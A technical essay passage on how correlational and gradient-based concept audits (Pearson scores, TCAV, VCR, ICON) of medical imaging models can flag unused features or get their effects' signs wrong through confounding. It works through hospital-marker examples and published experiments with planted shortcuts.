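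Pooling images from different hospitals can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any one of them. Suppose that, in the data from Zech and colleagues, a marker appeared on every Mount Sinai image and no NIH image. Within either hospital, the marker would be useless for predicting pneumonia because it would never vary. In the pooled data, its correlation with the pneumonia label would be about 0.49 because the label was much more common at Mount Sinai. A correlational audit of an accurate model would therefore flag the marker even if the model ignored it.

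### Better models and larger probe sets

One might hope that false alarms fade as models improve. The product formula predicts the opposite, because a more accurate model's answers correlate more strongly with disease. If half the patients are sick and the model is right with probability $a$ in each group, the correlation between disease and answer is $2a - 1$. At the first hospital, the marker's score is then $0.8(2a - 1)$:

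| Model's accuracy | Marker's correlation with the answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.80 |

The false alarm grows with the model's accuracy, from none for a model that guesses at random to its strongest for a perfect model. This could mislead a developer who audits successive versions of a model. If accuracy rose from 75% to 90%, the marker's score would rise from 0.40 to 0.64, and the newer version would seem to rely more on the marker even though neither version used it. Janizek and colleagues explain in an appendix that their correlational score goes wrong in their synthetic test partly "because the model performs well".

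Collecting more images would not help either. With 1,000 images, the 95% confidence interval around 0.64 runs from about 0.60 to 0.68, and with 100,000 it shrinks to roughly 0.636 to 0.644. A larger probe set averages out random noise and so estimates the correlation more precisely, but the correlation is not an estimate of the interventional effect. Using it as one introduces a bias that stays the same on average however many images the auditor collects. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* likewise distinguishes random error from systematic error, which would remain even in an infinitely large study.

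*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, a paper on monitoring medical products, shows this with a simulation. The exposure has no effect on the outcome, but a weak confounder makes both slightly more likely. As the sample grows, the confidence interval narrows around a relative risk above 1, even though the true relative risk is 1.

Stricter significance thresholds fail for the same reason. An auditor who tests 20,000 concepts might apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. A concept's correlation then has to be about 4.7 standard errors from zero to count as significant. With 1,000 images, a correlation of 0.64 has a test statistic of about 26. The marker passes easily because its correlation is real, and the correction protects against correlations that appear by chance.

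A larger probe set can lengthen the list of false alarms. Suppose an unused feature has a correlation of only 0.05 with the answer, because it is weakly related to disease. In 1,000 images its test statistic would be around 1.6, too small to pass even the ordinary significance threshold. In 100,000 images it would be around 16. Yoo and Ioannidis call the general problem "precision without validity". They found the same pattern in a simulated regression with ten predictors, two of which had no effect but shared an unmeasured cause with the outcome. With 1,000 observations, those two looked much less convincing than the strongest real effects, but with a million they were nearly as significant.

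Ranking concepts by the size of their correlation would remove the 0.05 feature from the top of the list, but the marker would stay there because its correlation is large.

### Wrong signs and missed shortcuts

The same confounding can distort the score of a marker that the model does use. Suppose that adding the marker changes the output by the same amount $e$ in every image, and that the average output is higher by $g$ for sick patients than for well patients with the same marker status. Then

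$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid m=1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid m=0] = e + g\,\big(P(d=1 \mid m=1) - P(d=1 \mid m=0)\big).$$

The auditor wants to know $e$ but measures the whole right-hand side. At the first hospital, the difference in disease rates is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. For the model that reads only opacity, $e = 0$ and $g = 0.8$, which gives the same 0.64 as before.

Now take a model that learned from a hospital where this style of marker went with healthy patients, so that the marker lowers its pneumonia probability by 0.2. Its average outputs might be:

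| | Marker | No marker |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| No pneumonia | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In both rows, the marker reduces the output. But because 90% of the marked images show sick patients, the average output is 0.64 with the marker and 0.36 without it. The audit reports a positive association of 0.28 for a feature whose effect is −0.2. A hospital relying on this audit might worry about false diagnoses in healthy patients with the marker, when the greater danger is that the model misses pneumonia in sick patients with the marker.

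Janizek and colleagues built this reversal into their synthetic test. One feature had a correlation of −0.8 with the positive label in training and about +0.6 in the probe set, while another predicted the label perfectly in both. The model's answers could therefore track the label in the probe set and correlate positively with the first feature, whatever the model had learned about that feature. This is why the Pearson score so often got the direction wrong.

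The two terms can also cancel. If the marker lowers the output by 0.4 and $g = 0.5$, the difference at the first hospital is $-0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0$. The audit would not flag the marker, even though adding it to an image could lower the model's output for pneumonia from 0.9 to 0.5.

A marker that appears in every probe image is even harder to detect. Its correlation with the output is undefined, because the formula divides by the marker's standard deviation, which is zero. If a model added 0.3 to the pneumonia probability whenever the marker was present, every output would be 0.3 higher, and no ranking of images or concepts would reveal this. The auditor would get the same results from a model that added 0.3 to every image's probability, with or without the marker.

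In practice, the labelling model's scores for the marker would still vary a little from image to image, so the software would return a number, but it would reflect the labelling model's mistakes or other features that influence its scores. This could realistically happen at a hospital with one make of scanner. In the Spanish collection that Pedersen and colleagues studied, all the images from one manufacturer have an "R" in the corner, so an auditor who used only those images could not learn whether a model relied on the "R" being there.

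Markers that are almost always present cause a milder version of the problem. For a fixed difference in average output and a fixed spread of outputs, the correlation is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of images with the marker. This factor is 0.5 when half of the images have the marker and about 0.1 when 99% do.

### Audits based on errors

Some audits, including MA-MONET, look for concepts that are more common where the model makes mistakes. This approach would avoid the false alarm in the 1,000-radiograph example. The model is wrong on 10% of sick patients and 10% of well patients, so its error rate is 10% both with and without the marker.

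However, few medical models make equal shares of errors on the sick and the well. Keep the same hospital, and suppose that the model has a sensitivity of 70% (it detects 70% of pneumonia cases) and a specificity of 95% (it correctly clears 95% of the patients without pneumonia). It still ignores the marker. The error rates are

$$\text{with marker: } 0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 27.5\%,$$
$$\text{without marker: } 0.1 \times 0.30 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 7.5\%.$$

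The model is more than three times as likely to be wrong when the marker is present. It errs more often on sick patients, and most images with the marker show sick patients.

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, prove a general version of this result. If group membership tells you nothing more about the image once you know the label, the gap in accuracy between two groups is

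$$|P(d=1 \mid \text{group 1}) - P(d=1 \mid \text{group 2})| \times |\text{sensitivity} - \text{specificity}|.$$

Their condition as stated requires the whole image to be independent of the group given the label, so a visible marker violates it. But the proof needs this independence only for the model's answer, and a model that ignores the marker can meet that requirement. In the example, the formula gives $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.20$, the difference between 27.5% and 7.5%.

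The gap depends on sensitivity and specificity, so it changes when developers move the threshold for answering "pneumonia", even though moving the threshold doesn't involve the marker. A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false positives. If sensitivity rose to 95% and specificity fell to 70%, the error rates would swap, and the marker would seem to protect against mistakes. At some threshold in between, the gap would vanish.

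Real models can have a much larger imbalance than the one in this example. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a network to recognise enlarged hearts in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. On the test images its sensitivity was 47% and its specificity 94%. They then clustered the test images into 15 groups, in which the share of enlarged hearts ranged from 8% to 61%. If sensitivity and specificity had been the same in every group, accuracy would have ranged from about 90% in the group with the lowest share of enlarged hearts to 65% in the group with the highest. The observed range was 92% to 61%.

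The close match is partly a coincidence. Sensitivity varied from 10% to 98% between groups, so differences in disease rates cannot explain everything, as Bissoto and colleagues conclude. In the least accurate group, the network labelled nearly every heart as enlarged, so it caught 98% of the enlarged ones but correctly cleared only 2% of the rest. The clustering used the network's predictions, which probably helped create such a group. Still, the figures show how large an accuracy gap differences in disease rates alone could produce. Any feature more common in the groups with more disease could then look like a cause of errors.

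Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, use causal diagrams to work out when a performance gap between groups is harmless. Suppose two groups of patients have different disease rates, but sick patients look the same in both groups, as do healthy patients. A model that ignores group membership may then perform differently on the two groups overall, but adjusting for the disease rates removes the gap. If the disease looks different in the two groups, for instance because one has more severe cases, a gap can remain after the adjustment even if the model ignores group membership. This problem persists even with unlimited data and the best possible fit.

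Disease rates contribute to gaps in error rates between groups in real medical models. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports that some of these gaps shrank when Glocker and colleagues resampled their test sets to account for differences in race, age and disease prevalence.

### Noisy and leaky concept scores

A correlation of 0.64 assumes that the auditor knows exactly which images have the marker. In practice the auditor has only the labelling model's scores. If the errors in those scores are unrelated to both the disease and the target model's output, the product formula applies again:

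$$\text{corr}(\text{score}, f) = \text{corr}(\text{score}, m) \times \text{corr}(m, f).$$

Noise therefore shrinks the false alarm by an amount that depends on the labelling model. If scores for marked and unmarked images followed two bell curves of equal width, and half the images had the marker, MONET's mean AUC of 0.766 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.46 between score and marker. The false alarm would then fall from 0.64 to 0.29. With 1,000 images, a correlation of 0.29 would still pass the Bonferroni threshold for 20,000 concepts.

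Noise also lowers the scores of features the model does use. Suppose the labelling model recognises printed letters well and lung opacities poorly, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.5 between its scores and the true features. The model's answer depends only on opacity, so a perfect opacity score would have a correlation of 1 with the answer, but the actual score has a correlation of 0.5. The marker's score has a correlation of $0.95 \times 0.64 = 0.61$ with the answer, so the unused marker would rank above the feature that determines every answer.

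Scores can also be leaky, meaning that the score for one concept partly reflects another. A labelling model processes the whole image, so its score for the marker might rise when the lungs look hazy, perhaps because hazy lungs and that style of marker often appeared together in its own training images. Because this error depends on the disease, it can create a false alarm where the true marker would cause none. At the second hospital, for example, the marker appears equally often on sick and well patients' images, and its correlation with the model's answer is zero. If the marker's score were 1 for the marker plus 0.5 for opacity, the score's correlation with the model's answer would be about 0.45.

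*Writing a discussion section*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a similar example with people. In a study of depression and lung cancer, many cancer patients might falsely report symptoms of depression to express a need for care. People without cancer would do this less often, so the error could make the association look stronger than it is, contrary to the common assumption that measurement error only weakens associations.

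*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) warns that concept scores can help predict a model's output without being causally related to it. In *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) propose a two-stage regression to remove confounding information from the concepts, and report that it improved the ranking of concepts in their experiments. Recording the markers more accurately would not have been enough to prevent the auditor's mistake at the first hospital, where even a perfect record gives a correlation of 0.64.

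## Experiments with features planted in the data

Unlike in the previous section's worked examples, nobody knows in advance which features a real network uses, so an auditor cannot tell a false alarm from a correct report. Researchers get around this by planting features in images. They can then control what a model has the chance to learn, and add or remove the features afterwards to measure what it did learn.

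### A test without confounding

Janizek and colleagues drew simple pictures in which a program could switch two features, A and B, on or off. The eight pairs of features were red and green, square and circle, horizontal and vertical, hollow and filled, striped and solid, one object and many, left and right, and top and bottom. For each pair they made training sets of 400 pictures, half labelled "positive" and half "negative". They set the correlation between A and the positive label to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and gave B the opposite correlation.

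They then fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B, an open vision-language model, to complete the words "This image is" with one of the two labels. They used ten resampled training sets for each condition, which produced 400 fine-tuned models with two features to score in each.

To find out what a model had learned, the team ran it on 200 new pictures, 50 for each combination of features (both, neither, only A, only B). For each feature, they subtracted the average probability of "positive" on the 100 pictures without it from the average on the 100 with it. This difference measures the interventional effect even though it compares different pictures, because half the pictures with B have A, and so do half the pictures without B. It is unclear how the design works for the position pairs, since the appendix does not explain how a picture with a single ellipse can have it on both the left and the right.

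The team's own method, which uses the model's gradients to score concepts, correlated at 0.53 with the measured effects overall and at more than 0.6 for each of the six pairs that did not involve position. It had no significant positive correlation for the two position pairs. The Pearson score, which uses only CLIP's concept scores and the model's outputs, tracked the measured effects slightly better than the gradient score did.

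Janizek and colleagues give two reasons for this. The first, which is plausible, is that the Pearson score avoids the noise of fitting a concept direction to a few images. The second is that the training and probe pictures had similar distributions, but in most conditions the distributions differed. For instance, when A's correlation with the label was 1, no training picture had both features, while a quarter of the probe pictures did.

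A better explanation is that A and B were independent in the probe set, so there was no confounding. If half the pictures have a feature, its effect on the output is $e$, and the standard deviation of the outputs is $\sigma_f$, then the Pearson correlation between the feature and the output is

$$r = \frac{e}{2\sigma_f}.$$

The Pearson score could therefore differ in sign from the effect only if CLIP made labelling errors. The score and the measured effect also come from the same 200 outputs, so the good result was nearly guaranteed and is little evidence of how well the score would work on a hospital's own images.

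For two of the pairs, the team also changed the concept names after seeing the results. The words they had expected to matter for hollow and filled shapes did not have significant gradient scores, so they used the top-scoring words "loops" and "spots" instead. They likewise replaced "striped" and "solid" with "bars" and "cube". The new names fit the pictures, but choosing them this way favours the gradient score.

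### A test with a reversed correlation

For the harder test, Janizek and colleagues dropped the two position pairs and made the probe set disagree with the training set about B.

| Share of pictures with the feature | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Training set, positive label | 100% | 10% |
| Training set, negative label | 0% | 90% |
| Probe set, positive label | 100% | 80% |
| Probe set, negative label | 0% | 20% |

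These shares give B its correlation of −0.8 with the positive label in training and about +0.6 in the probe set. The team trained 60 models, using ten resampled training sets for each of six pairs, and counted how often each method gave A a positive score and B a negative one.

| | A scored positive | B scored negative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 98% | 92% |
| Pearson score | 100% | 18% |

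(The paper gives the two figures for A without saying which method each belongs to. The table assumes that they follow the order of the figures for B, with the gradient score first.)

The formula for confounded associations explains the 18%. In this probe set, 80% of the pictures with B also have A, compared with 20% of those without B. If A raises the output by $g$ and B changes it by $e$, the difference in average output between pictures with and without B is $e + 0.6g$. For example, if a model adds 0.8 for A and subtracts 0.1 for B, the difference is $-0.1 + 0.48 = 0.38$, so B looks like evidence for "positive".

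The Pearson score can still have the correct sign, however. If the model added 0.5 for A and subtracted 0.4 for B, the difference would be −0.1, and the score for B would correctly be negative. The sign is wrong only when B's effect is less than 60% of A's. Since the Pearson score was positive in 82% of cases, A probably mattered much more than B in most of the models, provided that CLIP labelled the shapes reasonably well.

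The paper does not report a measured effect of B for these 60 models, so the effect may even have been zero. The appendix treats a negative score as correct, on the reasoning that a model should learn from the training set that B counts against "positive". It also mentions a comparison of the scores with the true effects, but gives no result. Elsewhere it says that the model learned to "ignore or inversely weight" B.

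If the models used B as negative evidence, the Pearson score gave the wrong sign for a feature they used. If they did not use B, the Pearson score was a false alarm like the one about the hospital marker. The gradient score would then be a false alarm too, because it reported a negative influence in 92% of cases when B had no influence.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separate the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model's predictions. They judge explanations against the features that influence predictions, which they identify by removing parts of the input and observing the output. Janizek and colleagues did something similar in their test without confounding, but in their harder test they inferred the model's behaviour from its training data.

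That inference is uncertain. A alone was enough to label every training picture correctly, so a model didn't need B. The bar classifier that Goyal and colleagues trained ignored colour, even though colour had the same 90% to 10% split as B. But in the test without confounding, the gradient score tracked measured effects for these same six pairs, so its negative scores here are some evidence that the models did count B against "positive". Most of them probably gave B a modest negative weight. If so, the experiment shows that a correlational audit can get the sign of a feature's effect wrong, but it doesn't measure how often such an audit flags a feature with no effect.

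The test also counts only the sign of each score, so a tiny positive score counts the same as a large one. An auditor instead looks at the top of a ranked list, and the paper does not report how high B would have ranked among the thousands of words in the vocabulary.

The 60 models are less informative than 60 independent trials. Each pair contributes ten models trained on resamples of the same 400 pictures, and the probe pictures stay fixed. If CLIP labels one shape badly, this could affect all ten of that pair's scores. The Pearson score's 18% is 11 models, and ten of those could in principle come from a single pair.

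The team repeated both tests with OpenFlamingo-4B fine-tuned at an earlier layer, and with the smaller OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct fine-tuned at either layer. They report the same general pattern each time, so the result is unlikely to depend on one model or one choice of layer. However, all the runs used the same kinds of pictures, and real radiographs do not contain a single feature that always predicts the diagnosis.

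The result also does not directly apply to MA-MONET, which looks for concepts that are more common where a model makes mistakes. A model that relied on A would make almost no mistakes on this probe set, so MA-MONET would have few errors to analyze.

### Models that ignore a hospital tag

A direct test for false alarms needs images that contain a feature and a model that has been shown to ignore it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built such a test for an older kind of audit. Most of the methods they examined produce heatmaps meant to show which pixels mattered to an image classifier.

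The researchers used hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. They planted a shortcut by altering the training images of one class, for example by pasting a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the hand radiographs of children who had not reached puberty. They also planted stripes and a blurred background.

They then tested whether each classifier relied on the tag. They added the tag to untagged images that the classifier had not assigned to the tag's class, and counted how often it switched to that class. If it switched more than 85% of the time, they treated it as relying on the tag. They counted a classifier as normal only if it switched less than 10% of the time for every class and every planted signal. A normal classifier might still respond to the tag in a few images, but its reliance on the tag has been measured and is small.

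The *false alarm measure* compares the heatmaps from the two kinds of classifier for the same tagged images. A second version compares the normal classifier's heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. High similarity is bad because it means the heatmap would lead a practitioner to blame a tag that the classifier ignores. The team measured similarity with a standard index on which 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

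The table gives the similarity to the tag-only heatmap, first for classifiers that rely on the tag and then for classifiers that do not.

| Heatmap method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

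A useful method would produce heatmaps with a high similarity to the tag when the classifier relies on the tag, and a similarity near zero when it ignores the tag. The two scores are often close. For dogs, the plain gradient heatmap resembled the tag slightly more when the classifier ignored the tag than when it relied on it.

Each heatmap explains one image and involves no correlation across a probe set, so these false alarms do not come from confounding. They do show that an audit can flag a hospital tag on a radiograph even when an intervention has found little or no reliance on it. Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that uses concept activation vectors, and concluded that it was less prone to false alarms. They based this conclusion on significance tests rather than on a count of how often it was wrong.

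They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. A warning about possible spurious signals lowered the median rating of the normal classifier from 4 to 3 among participants who saw TCAV results and in the control group, which saw predictions without explanations. With the other two kinds of explanation, the median was the same with and without the warning. Only the group that had both the warning and the TCAV results gave a defective classifier a median rating below 3.

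*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a reply published later in 2022, introduced a different way to compare the explanations of models with and without a shortcut. It reached a more hopeful conclusion, that some methods may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts.

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) ran a related test on chest radiographs. They trained classifiers to detect enlarged hearts after adding a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted occlusion to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. For each explanation method, they calculated the share of the planted pixels that fell within the top 10% of highlighted pixels. At 0% the classifier could not learn the shortcut, so they expected a good method to score zero.

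Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the classifier relied on the planted feature. SHAP, which estimates how much each region of an image contributes to the prediction, came closer to the ideal, as did Attri-Net, a classifier designed to produce its own heatmaps. SHAP did extremely well with the small tag but poorly with the lines.

The 0% condition is a weaker test for false alarms than it appears, because Sun and colleagues included only images in which adding the feature flipped the classifier's prediction. The feature affected the prediction in those images, even if the classifier had never seen it in training, so a method that highlighted it would have been right. A proper test for false alarms would use the images they left out, where adding the feature did not flip the prediction.

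### Features that appear only in the audit

Researchers can also train an ordinary model and plant the feature only in the images they use to audit it. This resembles the hospital marker example, in which the model never learned the link between the marker and the disease.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, trained a small network to tell circles from squares, then added a bright pixel to the corner of every square in the test set. They scored explanation methods on how well the credit each method gave a feature matched the change in output when they masked that feature. With the pixel present, the score fell from 37% to 17% for SHAP and from 39% to 23% for Occlusion. Scores for two other methods also fell, and example heatmaps show several methods highlighting the pixel.

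Tan and colleagues treat credit for the pixel as an error because the network had not learned to use it. But Occlusion measures how much the output changes when part of an image is covered, so if it gives the pixel credit, covering the pixel changed the output. A network can respond to a feature that was absent from its training data, so that absence does not prove that changing the feature has no effect on the output.

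In the test closest to the hospital marker example, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without an artificial microscope-lens artefact. They then audited it on nine sets of images across which the correlation between the artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The network did not change, so any rise in the artefact's score had to come from the audit images.

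A linear probe measures how well a linear formula can recover a concept from a network's internal activations. The team scaled each method's scores to total 100% across 18 concepts, so an even split would give each concept about 5.6%. The probe's score for the artefact rose with the correlation and reached 12%. Scores from two kinds of concept activation vector stayed high throughout and fluctuated without a clear trend. The team's own method, ICON, scored the artefact below 1% in the last two layers.

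In another test, Rane and colleagues took a network that had learned to use the microscope artefact and audited it on images in which the artefact was often accompanied by a timestamp that had not appeared in training. The probe's score again followed the correlation, and the result from one of the activation-vector methods ranged from 0.5% to 11% across audit sets. This kind of false alarm has a different cause, because the unused feature is flagged for accompanying a shortcut that the model does use.

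Both tests assume that a network cannot rely on an artefact it never saw, so they have the same weakness as the bright-pixel experiment. The team also ran a simulation that avoids this assumption. They generated images from a known causal diagram and changed one concept at a time to measure its true importance to 90 trained networks. Of 100 concepts, 85 had no influence on the networks.

Some of those 85 irrelevant concepts were correlated with a concept that did matter. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear probe assigned to them grew by a factor of 8 to 12, and their marginal $R^2$, the share of variance that a concept explains by itself, grew by a factor of 8 to 16. The importance that ICON assigned to them grew by a factor of at most 1.2. At a network's final output, marginal $R^2$ is the square of the Pearson correlation, so its growth is the most direct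 evidence that the Pearson score would flag features with no effect.

ICON avoids most of these false alarms by analysing all the concepts together with the true diagnosis. It calculates how much of the variation in a layer each of them explains, and assigns any variation that several could explain to the strongest. Little variation would be assigned to a marker that merely accompanies pneumonia, because the diagnosis would already account for the marker's association with the model's answers. The same rule could hide a shortcut that a model does use, if the shortcut and the disease nearly always occur together. In the skin-cancer experiments, though, ICON did detect the microscope artefact when a network had learned it, and the artefact's share at the output rose to 43% as the shortcut became more common in training.

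ICON needs the model's internal activations, but an auditor who can see only outputs can instead use an ordinary regression that controls for the other concepts. In the simulation, this regression was slightly more accurate than ICON at the final output, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an audit would require true diagnoses.

Rane and colleagues also found what looks like a false alarm in real data with no planted features. They audited a network that estimates people's ages from brain scans, and the linear probe ranked employment status highest of all the concepts apart from age itself. Older people are more likely to have retired, so any accurate estimate of age will be associated with employment. When the team controlled for true age and seven other concepts, they found no significant link between employment status and the network's estimates.

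## Concept scores computed from the model's gradients

An auditor can control for the true answer, as Rane and colleagues did with age in the brain scans, only if labels are available. Janizek and colleagues' method, Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), needs no labels but does need access to the target model's internal activations. It estimates how the model's answer would change if those activations moved slightly in a direction that represents a concept. VCR is the gradient score that did better than the Pearson score in the synthetic test with a reversed correlation.

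### The steps of VCR

VCR starts from the same concept scores as the Pearson method. A labelling model, OpenCLIP, gives every probe image $i$ a cosine score $Y_{i,k}$ for every concept $k$. The auditor then runs the target model on each image with a fixed prompt and records its activations at one layer for the last token of the prompt, as a list $a_i$ of several thousand numbers.

Next, the auditor looks for a direction in these activations that tracks each concept. VCR uses ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights:

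$$w_k = \arg\min_w \sum_i (a_i \cdot w - Y_{i,k})^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2.$$

The *concept activation vector* (CAV) is the weight vector scaled to length one, $v_k = w_k / \|w_k\|$. Moving activations along $v_k$ raises the regression's estimate of the concept.

To connect the direction to the answer, let $S(a_i)$ be the log-probability of the answer of interest, such as "malignant", averaged over its tokens if the word has more than one. The gradient $\nabla S(a_i)$ lists the slope of this log-probability with respect to each activation. Its dot product with $v_k$ is a directional derivative, the slope along the concept's direction. VCR averages these slopes over the probe set:

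$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla S(a_i) \cdot v_k.$$

A positive $\psi_k$ means that moving the activations toward the concept makes the answer more likely. Because $\psi_k$ is an average, opposite effects in different images can cancel out.

Finally, the auditor repeats the procedure on resampled versions of the probe set and uses a t-test, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of concepts, to check whether the concept's mean score differs from zero. The test is more lenient than it looks. For chest radiographs, Janizek and colleagues used 25 random splits and about 10,000 concepts, so a concept could pass with a mean score about 1.2 standard deviations from zero, even if roughly one split in eight gave the opposite sign. With more splits, even smaller mean scores would pass, because the t-test treats the splits as independent although they all draw on the same images.

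Computing the scores for 328 skin photographs took 60 to 90 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Increasing the number of concepts from 500 to 20,000 added only 8 seconds.

VCR builds directly on two earlier methods. A team led by Been Kim introduced CAVs in 2018, together with a score called TCAV (testing with CAVs). In TCAV, the auditor collects images that show a concept and random images that mostly don't, trains a linear classifier to separate their activations, and uses the classifier's weights as the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of images in a class for which the directional derivative is positive. It ignores the size of the derivatives, which VCR keeps.

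Collecting example images for thousands of concepts would be very slow. *LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) replaced the hand-collected examples with a labelling model, CLIP. It trains each CAV so that its cosine similarities to the probe images' activations match CLIP's scores for the same images. VCR adapts this method to models that answer in words and drops some refinements that require labelled examples.

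Huang and colleagues judged their CAVs partly by how strongly each one pointed toward classes whose names a language model rated as related to the concept. A CAV scores well if it agrees with what people would expect a classifier to use. This measure cannot reveal false alarms, since a classifier may ignore a feature that sounds relevant.

### When the score clears an unused marker

In the hospital marker example, VCR should give the marker a score of zero. Whether it does depends on how the auditor fits the CAV. Suppose the activations have two axes, one for opacity and one for the marker. Each has variance 1 in the probe set, and their correlation is 0.8. The model's output equals the opacity value, so its gradient is $(1, 0)$ everywhere. The labelling model scores the marker perfectly.

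The ridge weights for the marker are then

$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\1\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}0.8\lambda\\0.36+\lambda\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

(The penalty here is per image, so with 400 images, a value of 1 corresponds to $\lambda = 400$ in VCR's formula.) The marker's score is the first entry of this vector after the vector is scaled to length one.

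| Ridge penalty | Marker's score | Opacity's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Very large | 0.62 | 0.78 |

Without a penalty, the regression recovers the marker's own axis, and VCR correctly scores the marker as unused. A ridge penalty tilts the CAV toward opacity, so the unused marker gets a positive score. This happens because few images show the marker without opacity or opacity without the marker. The activations therefore vary much more in the direction where both rise together (variance 1.8) than in the direction where one rises and the other falls (variance 0.2). Ridge regression shrinks coefficients most along the low-variance direction, which is the one that distinguishes the marker from opacity.

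With a very large penalty, VCR turns into a correlational audit. The ridge weights become proportional to $\sum_i a_i Y_{i,k}$, so if $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient, and the auditor has subtracted the averages from activations and concept scores,

$$\psi_k \approx \frac{\sum_i (\bar{g} \cdot a_i)\, Y_{i,k}}{\left\|\sum_i a_i Y_{i,k}\right\|}.$$

$\bar{g} \cdot a_i$ is a linear approximation of the model's output on image $i$, so the numerator is proportional to the covariance between the concept score and this approximate output. The Pearson score measures essentially the same thing.

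Setting the penalty to zero doesn't by itself solve the problem. VCR typically has thousands of activations per image and only hundreds of images, so without a penalty infinitely many weight vectors fit the concept scores perfectly. The usual choice is the shortest of them, which has a similar tilt. Suppose the activations include 4,000 further dimensions of unrelated variation, each with variance 0.05, and the auditor has 200 images. On the two axes that matter, the shortest solution behaves roughly as if there were a penalty of $4{,}000 \times 0.05 / 200 = 1$. The marker's score is then about 0.37 and opacity's about 0.64. Both are lower than in the table because part of each CAV points into the unrelated dimensions, but the marker's score is still 59% of opacity's, as it is in the table with a penalty of 1.

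More images would help here, unlike with the Pearson score. In this example, an unpenalised regression recovers the marker's axis exactly once there are more images than activation dimensions. The images need no labels, and VCR's running time grows in proportion to their number, so 10,000 images should take less than an hour. Janizek and colleagues used 400 of the more than 224,000 radiographs in CheXpert, fitting the CAVs on 200 at a time, and could easily have used many more.

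However, three problems would remain with any number of images. If the marker and opacity always occur together in the probe set, the images cannot be used to tell which one a CAV represents. Ridge regression then splits the weight equally and gives each a score of 0.71. It would give the same two scores for a model that used only the marker.

Leaky concept scores would also remain a problem. If the marker's score is again 1 for the marker plus 0.5 for opacity, an unpenalised regression reproduces that mixture, and the marker gets a score of 0.45 even though the model does not use it.

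The third problem arises when the target model has discarded the marker before the layer that the auditor examines, so the activations encode opacity but not the marker. The regression can still predict the marker from opacity because the two are correlated, and the resulting CAV is the opacity axis. Scaled to length one, this CAV gives the marker a score of 1, the same as opacity's. Checking how well the CAV predicts the marker would not expose the mistake, because its predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with the true marker.

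### False alarms from concept directions in experiments

The best measured parallel to the hospital marker comes from the coloured bars of Goyal and colleagues. For the network that ignored colour despite the 90% to 10% split in its training data, TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the maximum. The same happened to a lesser degree with a much weaker correlation:

| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | Measured effect of colour | Difference in average output by colour | TCAV score |
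|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TCAV thus gave a colour with no effect, in the 90% to 10% case, the same score as a colour with an effect of 0.58. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class caused this error. In the two-axis example, even a slight tilt in the CAV is enough to cause a similar error. With a ridge penalty of only 0.0025, the marker's CAV tilts so slightly toward opacity that VCR gives it a score of about 0.006, but the TCAV score would be 1.0 because the derivative is positive for every image. VCR improves on TCAV here because it uses the size of the derivative.

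Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied this tilt, which they call entanglement, in *Explaining Explainability*. They trained networks on computer-drawn shapes to detect, among other things, striped triangles. In one version of the data, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and only "stripes" and "triangle" got consistently high TCAV scores. In another version, only triangles could be red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and "red" also got a high TCAV score.

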